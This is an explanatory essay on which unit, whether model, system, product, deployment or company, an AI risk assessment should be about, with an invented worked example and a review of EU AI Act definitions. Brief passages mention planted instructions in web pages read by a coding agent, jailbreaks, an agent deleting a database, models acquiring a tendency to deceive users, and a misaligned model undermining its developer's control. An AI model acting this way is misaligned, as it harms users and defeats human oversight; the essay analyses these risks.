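# Units of Analysis in AI Risk Assessment: Model, System, Product and Deployment

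## What an AI risk assessment can be about

An AI risk assessment is a judgement of how likely an AI model, system, product or deployment is to cause a harm, and how bad the harm would be. Developers write these assessments before a launch, outside evaluators and regulators check them, and customers rely on them. Whichever of the four is being assessed is the unit of analysis, and people often leave it unnamed. For example, someone who says "the model is safe" may mean that the trained network could not help anyone cause the harm, whatever they built around it. They may instead mean that the network with its filters and settings does not produce harmful output, or that a company's branded product, with its age checks and terms of use, is fit for the public. Or they may mean only that the staff of one hospital can use it to draft discharge letters without hurting patients. These four claims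 need different evidence, and any of them can be true while another is false.

The trouble comes partly from the habit of assuming that safety belongs to models, which AI Snake Oil's 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* describes as pervasive among people who work on AI and almost never stated. It also comes from inconsistent vocabulary. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no consistent definition of "AI model" or "AI system". They also point out that companies often sell a network together with filters and standing instructions and call the whole package a "model".

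### The parts of a working AI service

The weights at the centre of a model are the numbers that set how strongly each node of a neural network acts on the next. Training adjusts them repeatedly, and they usually stay fixed after launch. They can't compute anything without an architecture, which, in the narrow sense Sun and colleagues use, is the full specification of which operations run, in what order, and where each weight enters. The term "transformer" names the most common design family, but it is too broad to specify an architecture in this sense because many different models are transformers. The weights and architecture together turn an input into an output. For a language model, that output is a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

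The system prompt is text that the operator places before every user's input. It can specify a tone, a persona or subjects to avoid. The operator can rewrite it in minutes without changing the model's weights.

Sampling settings, of which temperature is the best known, determine how software picks the next token from the model's scores. The probability of each token is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the token's score and T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a helpful answer, and the refusal is 100 times as likely at T = 1. Raising T to 2 without changing the model's weights reduces that ratio to its square root, so the refusal is only 10 times as likely and helpful answers rise from about 1% of replies to about 9%.

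A scaffold, or harness, is software that runs the model in a loop. A 2026 engineering post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes it as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. The model's output contains a command in an agreed format. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the text so far, and calls the model again. Anthropic therefore says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. The commands operate tools, such as a web browser, a calculator, a terminal or a payment form. Retrieval fetches outside text at the time of use, from the web or a company database, and adds it to the model's input.

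The remaining parts mostly exist to prevent harm. Filters screen inputs and outputs. The operator monitors the running service for problems, sometimes after they have happened. User accounts link requests to a person, which lets the operator check ages, cap usage and ban people. Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down certain requests, is also an important safeguard, but it is part of the model because it changes the weights.

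### Model, system, product, deployment

A model is the trained weights together with the architecture needed to run them. Sun and colleagues propose a similar working definition for present-day neural networks, although some components remain hard to classify, such as a filter that is itself a trained network.

A system is one or more models plus the interface, settings and other components that let them take input and produce effects. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) distinguish GPT-5, an OpenAI model that processes text, images and audio, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. An assessor who tests only the largest model may miss a smaller one that produces many of the replies. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli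 and colleagues (2024) use a broader unit, a "macrosystem" that includes the human contractors who review flagged outputs, because the safety of the whole may depend on them.

A product is a system as a company offers it to customers, with a name, terms, a price and safeguards. The company can replace the model's weights and keep selling the product under the same name. It can also offer one system as two products, such as a consumer plan and a business plan with different usage limits.

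A deployment is a model or system made available in a particular setting to particular users, who may be the developer's own staff. Some authors use the word for an event or a stage. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real-world use, defines it as the phase of a project in which a system goes into operation. What matters for a risk assessment is the resulting arrangement, including who uses the system, for what, with which permissions, and who checks the output.

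### One set of weights, four offerings

Suppose a developer trains one set of weights, Tarn-1, and offers it in four ways. The developer, the offerings and all their figures are invented.

| Part | Research endpoint | Chat app | Coding agent | Free download |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights and architecture | Tarn-1 | Tarn-1 | Tarn-1 | Tarn-1, until someone retrains it |
| System prompt | Researcher's choice | Developer's | Developer's, plus customer's project notes | Downloader's choice |
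| Sampling settings | Researcher's choice | Fixed | Fixed | Downloader's choice |
| Scaffold and tools | None | Web search only | Loop with terminal, files and internet | Downloader's choice |
| Retrieval | None | Web pages | Customer's code, web pages | Downloader's choice |
| Filters | None | On input and output | On text; a person approves some commands | None, unless the downloader adds them |
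| Monitoring | Logs | Automated, with human review | Automated, on traffic to the developer | None |
| Accounts | 40 vetted researchers | Adults with verified accounts | Paying businesses | None |

A researcher using the research endpoint and a member of the public using the chat app might both ask Tarn-1 for working ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The research endpoint is a network address that gives outside researchers, vetted by the developer, almost direct access to the model. They get whatever the weights produce under their chosen prompt and temperature, including trained refusals. In the chat app, an input filter checks the request, an output filter checks the answer, and the user may lose their account for trying. Tarn-1 is equally able to write the program in both cases, but the app's user is less likely to get it. The app also brings harms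 that barely exist at the endpoint, because members of the public will act on its answers about their medicines and debts.

The coding agent can cause harm without anyone reading its output, because that output is run as commands. A mistaken command can wipe a customer's database. A web page that the agent retrieves may also contain planted instructions. Filters that the developer built for conversation may do little to stop harmful commands, since a command that deletes files looks the same whether or not the files matter.

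The download includes only what is listed in the first row of the table. The weights retain the effects of refusal training, but anyone with the file can train the model further until its refusals weaken, and the developer can neither monitor nor recall the file. Bengio and colleagues use the term "model release" for making a model itself accessible to others, as opposed to deploying a system with tools and interfaces. The term covers network access as well as downloadable weights, so it would also apply to the research endpoint, even though the developer can switch that endpoint off at any time.

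### Capability and risk

A capability is something a model or system can do. A risk is the chance that a harm happens in use, together with its severity. Capability also depends on conditions. Bengio and colleagues define it as what something can do "in specific conditions", and *CIRCLE* ties it to specified inputs and conditions. For example, Tarn-1 in the coding agent can run a program it has written, read the error message and try again, but through the bare endpoint it gets one attempt unless the researcher builds that loop.

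Safety engineers distinguish a hazard from a risk. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines a hazard as a condition that can lead a system to produce harm. The risk depends on how probable and how severe that harm is. In her worked example, the hazard is a language model whose completions encode bias and so disproportionately harm or benefit some groups. She rates the severity "critical", because the result may be injury to several people, and the likelihood "occasional", between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. An assessor could not determine either rating from the model's weights alone. The severity of a biased sentence differs greatly between a novelist's draft and a loan decision, and the likelihood has to be stated relative to some unit, such as per reply, per user or per year.

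*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) goes further and treats risk as arising only when people deploy a system for a specific question or decision. It divides this risk into system influence, which is the weight the AI's output carries alongside other evidence, and decision consequence, which covers how severe and how probable an error would be and how easily someone would catch it in time. By that measure, the coding agent poses a larger risk where its changes go live unread than where an engineer reads every change, even though the software is the same.

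One offering can be less capable than another and still be more dangerous. If each of the 40 researchers asks the endpoint for ransomware once a day and one request in five succeeds, the endpoint produces 8 working programs a day, all for people who study them. If the chat app receives 50,000 such requests a day and 1 in 10,000 succeeds, it produces only 5. But the app is more dangerous if those requests come from people who intend to use the ransomware, even though the endpoint's success rate is 2,000 times higher.

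An assessment can also address how much of that danger is new. Bengio and colleagues use "marginal risk" for how much a release raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If an equally capable model is already free online, the Tarn-1 download may add little risk, however capable it is. An assessor can reasonably report either total or marginal risk, but has to say which.

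### A complete risk claim

A risk claim that someone else can check includes the unit, its version, the conditions of use, the harm, a measured rate or a threshold, and a date. Most of these elements come from older safety engineering. Clymer and colleagues adapt the "safety case", a structured argument used in six British industries. They ask developers to show that the probability of a described system causing a catastrophe, in a described setting and during a stated period, is below an acceptable level, for example 0.1%. Extending the period requires a new assessment. They also ask developers to break "won't cause a catastrophe" into outcomes concrete enough to check, such as the weights leaving the server. Developers must also defend their assumptions about the setting, for instance that companies with permission to retrain the model will follow the terms of service.

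The harm needs its own entry because a system can perform well and still cause it. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for equating safety with a system doing what its makers intended. In her example from automated driving, a car meets a requirement by taking the correct lane for its turn, but it is safe only if it does not force another road user to brake or swerve hard. Similarly, the coding agent meets its requirement when it deletes a database on a customer's clear instruction, even if the deletion causes harm.

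Driving is the source of her answer on conditions, too. Engineers there write down an operational design domain, the specific circumstances in which a vehicle is meant to behave properly, and Khlaaf argues that the lack of anything similar had made the risk of general-purpose models intractable to evaluate. For the chat app the developer can supply one, since it controls the prompt, the filters and the list of users. "The model is safe" then becomes something like this:

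> When adults with verified accounts use release 4.2 of the Tarn chat app (Tarn-1 weights, system prompt 12, filter set 5) on the developer's own website, fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts to obtain working ransomware succeed. Testers made 30,000 attempts between 1 and 14 September 2026, and none succeeded.

If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of 30,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. So the testers can rule out a higher success rate with 95% confidence, provided that their attempts were independent and resemble those of real attackers. The second condition is the weaker one, because, as Clymer and colleagues warn, users may collectively spend more effort on getting round a model's refusals than evaluators did.

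This claim could hold even if Tarn-1 wrote excellent ransomware, because the filters may be doing all the work. It therefore gives no support to the download, where the developer controls no prompt, filter or account and the conditions have to include whatever a stranger might do:

> The Tarn-1 weights published on 1 October 2026 give a person with no programming training little help in making working ransomware, even if that person retrains them to remove refusals, attaches any scaffold available in September 2026 and spends $10,000 on computing. In a trial that ended on 20 September 2026, the success rate of novices with the weights and this budget was at most 2 percentage points higher than that of novices with a search engine (upper end of the 95% interval).

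This is a claim about marginal risk, and it relies on what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, including on unmonitored servers. The argument's strength depends on how well testers can imagine the ways a model might be used. Clymer and colleagues concede that testers will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task, and suggest that developers could watch for better ones and reassess. If a reassessment goes badly, the developer can add a filter to the chat app or withdraw it, but copies of the downloadable model are already on other people's machines.

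## Choosing the unit that fits the risk

The chat app and the free download of Tarn-1 needed separate claims about ransomware because the developer controls the model's surroundings only in the app. In a March 2024 essay for AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that, with a few exceptions, questions about a model's safety are meaningless until the context of use is specified. If they are right, tests of a model on its own can settle very few risk claims.

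### Whether safety is a property of models

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that harm depends on context, which is usually missing from the model's input. Someone who wants to misuse a model can leave out the incriminating part of the plan and ask only for help that looks innocent. This problem is different from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's trained refusals and which they think developers could perhaps fix. They cite research finding that true but misleading content on social media contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false content did. So even a model that never wrote a falsehood could supply a disinformation campaign with accurate news summaries, to which the campaigner would add the misleading framing.

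Narayanan and Kapoor make four recommendations. First, defences against misuse should sit mainly where attackers use a model's output. Second, assessors should measure marginal risk separately for each kind of misuse. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged the marginal risk of openly released models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for non-consensual intimate images, though an assessor would have to redo the first estimate for any later model. Third, because any model can be misused, red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, should give early warning of new attacker capabilities. Fourth, outsiders should lead the red teaming, because a developer that builds the best possible hacking tool around its own model may discover a danger it cannot fix, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

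The essay's exceptions are outputs that are a problem however they are used, such as sexual abuse images of children and memorised copyrighted text. The essay first included non-consensual intimate images too, but later dropped the example because a model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented, so it can only refuse all nudes. Many developers accept that restriction, but refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. This correction suggests a more practical test than the essay's title does, which is how much legitimate use would disappear if the model refused everything that resembles the harmful request.

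Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask what makes an output harmful, while O'Keefe asks where a safeguard would help. A safeguard in the weights can be worth having even if the weights alone do not determine the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves deny that aligning models is useless. *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, supports O'Keefe's mixed view. It sorts controls into changes to the training data, changes to the weights or internal representations, and guardrails on a running system. It recommends combining these layers because each has its own typical failures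 when a developer relies on it alone.

The phishing email is the example that best supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. It tells an employee about an urgent deadline and asks them to click a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives, and marketing departments send similar emails every day. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses can stop the email regardless of who wrote it. A provider can also review an account's hundreds of past queries, which reveal more than any single request. The argument weakens when one agent both writes the email and builds the fake login page, because the agent then has the incriminating context in its input. But an attacker can split the work between accounts or models.

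For pathogens the result is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that information on how to create them is already on the internet, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, culturing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most questions about these steps concern synthetic biology in general, so guaranteeing that a model never helps would mean making it refuse all bioengineering questions. But a developer can make an attacker less likely to succeed by leaving a narrow body of dangerous material out of the training data, and the model can still help with the rest of the field. O'Keefe seems right about this much, although *Position* lists two open problems for such controls: the same knowledge serves good and bad ends, and a model may combine things it learned separately. Refusing a wider range of virology questions would do little harm in a public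 chat app but a great deal in a vaccine laboratory. That is a reason to put the wider restriction in the system, where it can differ between groups of users.

Publishing the weights reverses the phishing result, because the developer can then put safeguards only in the model itself, even if a stranger can later remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on defences elsewhere. They also propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Those standards would cover a company renting out access to a copy of Tarn-1, but not someone running it on their own computer.

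### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for work on a general model before anyone knows its applications, such as testing whether it can evade human control or explain how to make bombs. "Downstream" safety is the older practice of assessing a system in its operating context. In the paper's example, a humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the controls include a limit on the force it can apply. When the same robot works in a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

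Downstream engineers begin with a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, trace it back to the faults that could cause it, and design the system so that no single fault is enough to cause it. They may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours. Upstream evaluators report jailbreak success rates in the tens of percent. McDermid and colleagues observe that these rates look very far from acceptable, but that nobody can tell whether they are acceptable without a context of use, which the upstream frameworks largely lack.

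The car industry can assess a part before knowing where it will go, and the standard ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". One of the three authors advised on one, a flat electric motor. A car might have one on each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one on each front wheel, or motors only at the rear. Covering all these arrangements was harder than analysing one actual design, and a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than there are ways to place the motor.

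In one medical case, the context changed the answer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors' own judgments.

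An assessor who looked only at single deployments would also miss common mode failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time. A filter built from the same underlying model as the chatbot it guards may have the same blind spots. On a larger scale, the booking systems for every form of transport might fail together. McDermid and colleagues note that a maritime regulator has neither the legal powers nor the capacity to look for such failures, and would give the task to national AI regulators. They would also connect the two kinds of assessment in one modular safety case, where the argument about the general model supports the argument about the system. For example, upstream testers might report that a model does worse when conditions differ from its training data. The downstream team would then ask how a move from French to German road signs affects a particular car.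 McDermid and colleagues say this link still needs to be researched.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) covers catastrophic misuse involving cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, along with some loss-of-control risks. It focuses on systems, including their tools, scaffolding and interfaces, although these are the usual upstream concerns and one might expect them to be assessed in models. The paper's reason is that most risk modelling would assess the whole system. A risk model traces a causal path from hazard to harm and estimates the likelihood and severity along it, and a system's components can change the odds at each step. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack needs three successive steps, and that an amateur advised by a bare model has a probability of 0.5 of completing the first, 0.1 of completing the second if the first succeeds,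 and 0.1 of completing the third if the second succeeds. The whole attack then succeeds 0.5% of the time. If a scaffold that runs and corrects code raises each of the last two probabilities to 0.4, the attack succeeds 8% of the time, 16 times as often, with the same model weights.

### Regulating the company instead

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that US law on the most capable AI should apply mainly to the companies that develop it. As an illustration, it suggests covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI.

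One objection to rules that apply to models above a technical threshold is that the threshold soon becomes outdated. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when it uses more compute to answer. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training compute was almost certainly below the threshold. Regulators would also have to decide whether training compute includes failed runs or the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A rule that applied to models with specified dangerous properties would avoid these problems, but it would also give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

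Critics of rules on uses argue that such rules are too broad and apply too late. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, a firm advertising a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment because the platform's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement. And if a model develops a tendency to deceive its users during training, those users can do little about it.

A rule that applies to companies could also cover risks that don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an algorithmic secret, or an employee might sabotage safety-critical systems. A developer might also own two systems that pose a serious risk only when they work together, such as a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the company could report at regular intervals, and before major decisions, on whatever it is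 training, storing or deploying. Under this arrangement, nobody would have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one.

Companies might try to escape regulation by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to look through such arrangements, and that few firms could credibly claim to be at the frontier. But they concede that they have no very good answer for regulating models well behind the frontier if dangerous capabilities spread to them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts whom the governor convened after his veto, warns that thresholds based on a developer's properties "may inadvertently ignore key players", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Its example is employee headcount.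 Research spending is surely a better guide, but it would still miss a small firm that caught up cheaply.

Compute thresholds also have defenders. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* says training compute is relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model. In Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, the threshold only selects which models to test, and any restrictions depend on the test results. This answers the complaint that compute is a poor measure of danger, but not the one about o1-mini, which the threshold would never have selected. California has since combined the two approaches. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous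 year.

A company can be the right target for a law, but it is too large a unit for most risk claims, because "this developer is safe" doesn't specify a version, users or harm. The company's practices do belong in the assessment when the risk is loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot reliably stop it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the relevant properties to appear during training, if they appear at all, which is also when capabilities are hardest to measure. A misaligned model might then help build its successors or monitor the company's security. No product exists at that point, so the unit is an internal deployment, which includes the checkpoint in use, its tools and permissions, and the monitoring around it, whether or not the law counts this as deployment.

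### Matching risks to units

One release can fall under several rows of this table, and a result for one unit supports a claim about another only with further argument.

| Risk | Unit that fits | Reason | What another unit would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing and other misuse that resembles ordinary work | Deployment, including accounts and the victims' defences | The harmful part is outside the model's input | In a model test the request looks innocent |
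| Help with a pathogen through a hosted service | System, with its filters and user vetting | These affect who gets which answers | A bare-model test leaves out both the filters and the help that tools add |
| Misuse of published weights | Model, plus any retraining or scaffold a stranger could add | The developer's other safeguards stay behind | A chat-app test gives credit for filters the downloader does not have |
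| Sexual abuse images of children | Model, then the system around it | The output is harmful in every context | A review of one deployment leaves the ability in place for all the others |
| Cyberattack by an agent | System, with scaffold and tools | The attack takes many steps, and tools change the odds at each | A bare-model test can greatly understate the risk |
| Children using an adult service, or customers misled about its limits | Product | Age checks, terms and advertising come with the product | A system test leaves out who can sign up and what the company promised |
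| Accident in a particular hospital, factory or road network | Deployment | The people at risk and the useful controls differ by place | Good accuracy elsewhere may hide local failures |
| The same fault in many services at once | Shared model, across all its deployments | The services have a common cause of failure | Each service may pass its own assessment |
| Loss of control during training or internal use | Internal deployment: checkpoint, tools, permissions and monitoring | The harm can come before any launch | A product assessment starts too late, and a test of the final model skips earlier checkpoints |
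| Theft of algorithmic secrets, or sabotage by staff | Company | The risk depends on security, vetting and governance | Every model may pass while the secret leaks |

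## Checking whether the law sees an AI system

An assessor who picks the system as the unit of analysis still has to check whether it is legally an "AI system". The EU AI Act applies only to systems that meet the definition in its Article 3(1), apart from separate rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, so whether software meets the definition is weak evidence about its risk.

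### From the OECD to Article 3(1)

Most of the wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly high-income countries. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Member countries revised the Recommendation's definition of an AI system in November 2023, and EU legislators adopted nearly the same words in 2024.

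| Part of the definition | OECD, 2019 | OECD, November 2023 | Article 3(1), 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | As in 2023 |
| What the system does | "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | As in 2023 |
| Kinds of output | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus "content" | As in 2023 |
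| Environments it influences | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | As in 2023 |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | As in 2019 |
| Adaptiveness | Absent | Systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD dropped "human-defined" because people don't program every objective directly. A large language model, for instance, acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through further training on people's feedback. The OECD added "content" to make clear that generative AI is included, although it regards content as technically a subset of the other outputs. It replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments, which also accept a system's actions and send inputs back, are real too. It removed the older phrase about autonomy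 because the phrase could suggest that a single system's autonomy rises and falls over time. The Act kept that phrase, which seems harmless, since the Commission asks only whether a system has some independence from people.

Sun and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the EU's 2021 draft adapted the OECD's 2019 definition, the OECD revised that definition with the EU negotiations in mind, and the final Act moved closer to the revision.

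### How "model" changed its meaning

The OECD's idea of a model changed more than its idea of a system. *The technical landscape*, a 2019 OECD background chapter, divides an AI system into sensors that collect data, operational logic that turns the data into a recommendation, prediction or decision, and actuators that act on the result. People can serve as the sensors or actuators, as when bank staff act on a credit score. The model is "a representation of all or part of the system's external environment", and using it to reach an outcome is a separate step. Such a model is like a road map, which shows the roads but doesn't choose a route. This view comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, where a model predicts what an action would do and another part of the agent chooses the action.

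The OECD's (2022) framework for classifying AI systems still called models "actionable representations" of the environment, but added that they "interact with" it. It also simplified its diagram by merging several elements, such as data collection with the data itself. Sun and colleagues point out that the new diagram puts "AI model" where the operational logic had been, so the text still defines something like a map while the diagram shows the part that makes the decisions. They also object that a model can't interact with anything by itself. In a driverless car, the model produces an output and the vehicle brakes. Similarly, a shop's recommendation model estimates what a customer likes, while other components gather live data and insert paid promotions. If the model has all the same inputs and outputs as the system, the two terms are hard to tell apart.

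In its framework, the OECD notes that most AI systems in real use combine several models with other software, and gives Google Photos as an example. When a user searches by date, software designed by people looks up the date stored with each photo. When the user searches for "flowers", an AI model recognises what is in the pictures. A test of the recognition model would therefore not detect errors in the date search.

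In March 2024 the OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum on the revised definition. The OECD acknowledges there that people interpret "model" differently, and for its own purposes calls a model "a core component of an AI system used to make inferences from inputs". But Sun and colleagues find four other senses in the same document: a representation, a function from inputs to outputs, a description of how an environment changes, and a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation). The last departs most from 2019. Some systems learn by trial and error which action to take, without learning to predict its consequences. Specialists call this "model-free" learning, but in the 2024 sense these systems do have a model, the policy.

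Moving away from representation made sense because it is hard to say what environment a chatbot's weights represent, especially after later training has made the chatbot less like the text it first learned from, and because people rely on it to perform tasks directly. The newer sense suits such a network better, but the OECD kept the older senses alongside it. That may not matter much in a voluntary standard, and the OECD's post *What is AI?* explains that the definition "intentionally does not address the issue of liability". It is more of a problem in the Act, which assigns different duties to companies that supply models and those that supply systems.

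In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT because of how OpenAI had collected and processed the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT then used. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that the ban and the remedy applied to the service, while the data may already have become embedded in the model.

Their survey suggests that the neglect of "model" is widespread. Across academic papers and regulatory and policy documents, they counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. They searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onwards that used a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They left out papers on particular applications, and only 37 of the 896 records qualified. They searched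 the regulatory and policy documents by hand, up to October 2025, focusing on the EU, the United States and China.

The ratio is rough, because Sun and colleagues did not remove definitions that appeared in both searches. Still, it fits their observation that many texts define a model only as part of a system, or define a subtype such as the general-purpose model without defining "model" itself. They trace most official definitions to the OECD and, through it, to Russell and Norvig. They date the OECD's first formal definition of "AI model" to 2022, which looks wrong because the 2019 chapter already has one.

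### The seven elements

The European Commission issued its guidelines on the definition of an AI system, C(2025) 5053, on 29 July 2025. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. They explain the Act as it stood on that date, so readers may need to check for later amendments. The guidelines divide the definition into seven elements and a system's life into two phases, building and use. An element may appear in only one phase.

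Three of the elements exclude very little software. A system must be machine-based, which covers any combination of hardware and software and would include quantum or biological computers. It must produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. These outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment, and even a flow of data counts as an environment. The Commission adds that a recommendation becomes a decision if software applies it automatically, for example when a recruitment tool's suggested candidate gets the job without anyone reviewing the choice.

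Autonomy is a necessary element, but it is easy to satisfy. The Commission excludes only systems designed to work solely under full manual control. A system that generates an output nobody specified exactly has enough autonomy, even if a person typed in every input.

The system must also have explicit or implicit objectives, which differ from its intended purpose. The Commission gives the example of a company's virtual assistant. Its objective may be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose may be to help one department with certain tasks. The intended purpose also depends on the instructions for use and on how the company fits the assistant into its work. The objectives therefore belong to the system, but assessing the intended purpose requires information about the product or deployment.

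Adaptiveness means that a system learns while in use, so the same input may later produce a different result. Under Article 3(1), a system "may" be adaptive but does not have to be, so a chatbot whose weights never change after launch can still be an AI system. Risk assessment is much harder when a system does adapt. As the OECD warns, later learning may invalidate what testers established at launch, so assurances would have to cover every future version under any data it might receive.

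The definition requires inference. Engineers usually use that word for running a finished model on a new input. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" more broadly, to include the building phase, when a system derives a model or algorithm from data or encoded knowledge. Two families of techniques qualify: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The second family includes early expert systems that diagnosed patients from their symptoms using knowledge supplied by doctors. Recital 12 of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, contrasts these techniques with software that follows "rules defined solely by natural persons". The distinction is hard to draw because people also wrote the rules in many expert systems. The difference is supposed to be that an expert system reasons from those rules to a conclusion about a new case.

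### What falls outside

The Commission excludes four groups of systems:

- Basic data processing, such as database queries, ordinary spreadsheets, and dashboards that show sales without recommending how to raise them.
- Classical heuristics, which use predefined rules of thumb to find a good enough answer.
- Systems that speed up or approximate established mathematical methods, such as machine learning that estimates cloud behaviour inside a physics-based weather simulation.
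- Simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.

The Commission concedes that some of these systems infer, but considers their capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output too limited. In practice, inference is necessary but not always sufficient to meet the legal definition of an AI system.

Chess programs show how unstable this boundary is. The Commission's example of a classical heuristic is a chess program that uses minimax, which looks ahead through possible moves, assuming the opponent will make the best replies. But the Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make software an AI system. The OECD, working from almost the same definition, discusses IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as an AI system because its good moves came from reasoning about how the game might continue. The OECD acknowledges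 a continuum between AI and other software, with no clear line, and says that users of its definition may need extra criteria to narrow it, as the Commission has in effect added.

Regression is a more consequential problem. Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding up the results. Logistic regression turns such a sum, s, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + exp(−s)). A person chooses the inputs, but an algorithm calculates the coefficients from data. The OECD listed both methods under machine learning in 2019 and again in its 2022 framework. Under paragraph 42 of the Commission's guidelines, however, the definition does not cover systems that improve mathematical optimisation or "accelerate and approximate" traditional optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods".

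Read narrowly, this sentence excludes only software that speeds up or approximates established calculations, but read widely, it excludes regression itself, whatever people use it for. Under the wide reading, a lender that used logistic regression to estimate whether applicants will repay would have none of the Act's duties for AI systems, although the applicants would face the same risk of an unfair refusal. The OECD's 2019 chapter, by contrast, uses credit scoring with a statistical model as an example of an AI system.

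The narrow reading fits the paragraph's heading, which is about improving optimisation, and the examples that follow it. It also fits recital 12, because nobody wrote the coefficients as rules. But the Commission's stated reason supports the wide reading. It says that these models can infer but "do not transcend" basic data processing, and treats many years of established use as a sign of this. The section on simple prediction likewise excludes any system whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could achieve. Its examples are mostly averages, though, and a regression on 30 facts about a borrower does much more than calculate an average. The narrow reading seems better, so until the Court rules, a lender that relies on the wide reading is taking a legal risk and should at least record which reading it used.

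### Three cases

Suppose an email provider trains a spam filter on hand-labelled messages, a lender writes a spreadsheet formula that marks "refuse" on every application with an income below 20,000 euros, and a developer builds a chat interface for a language model.

| Element | Trained spam filter | Spreadsheet formula | Language model with chat window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-based | Yes | Yes | Yes |
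| Autonomy | Yes, it classifies new mail by itself | Doubtful, since the lender specified each result | Yes, it writes text nobody specified |
| Adaptiveness (optional) | Only if it keeps learning | No | Not if the weights stay fixed |
| Objectives | Explicit, such as few sorting errors | Implicit in the rule | Largely implicit in the training |
| Inference | Yes, it learned patterns from labelled mail | No, a person wrote the rule | Yes, it learned to predict the next token |
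| Output | A prediction, or a decision if it moves mail | A decision, if the lender applies it automatically | Content |
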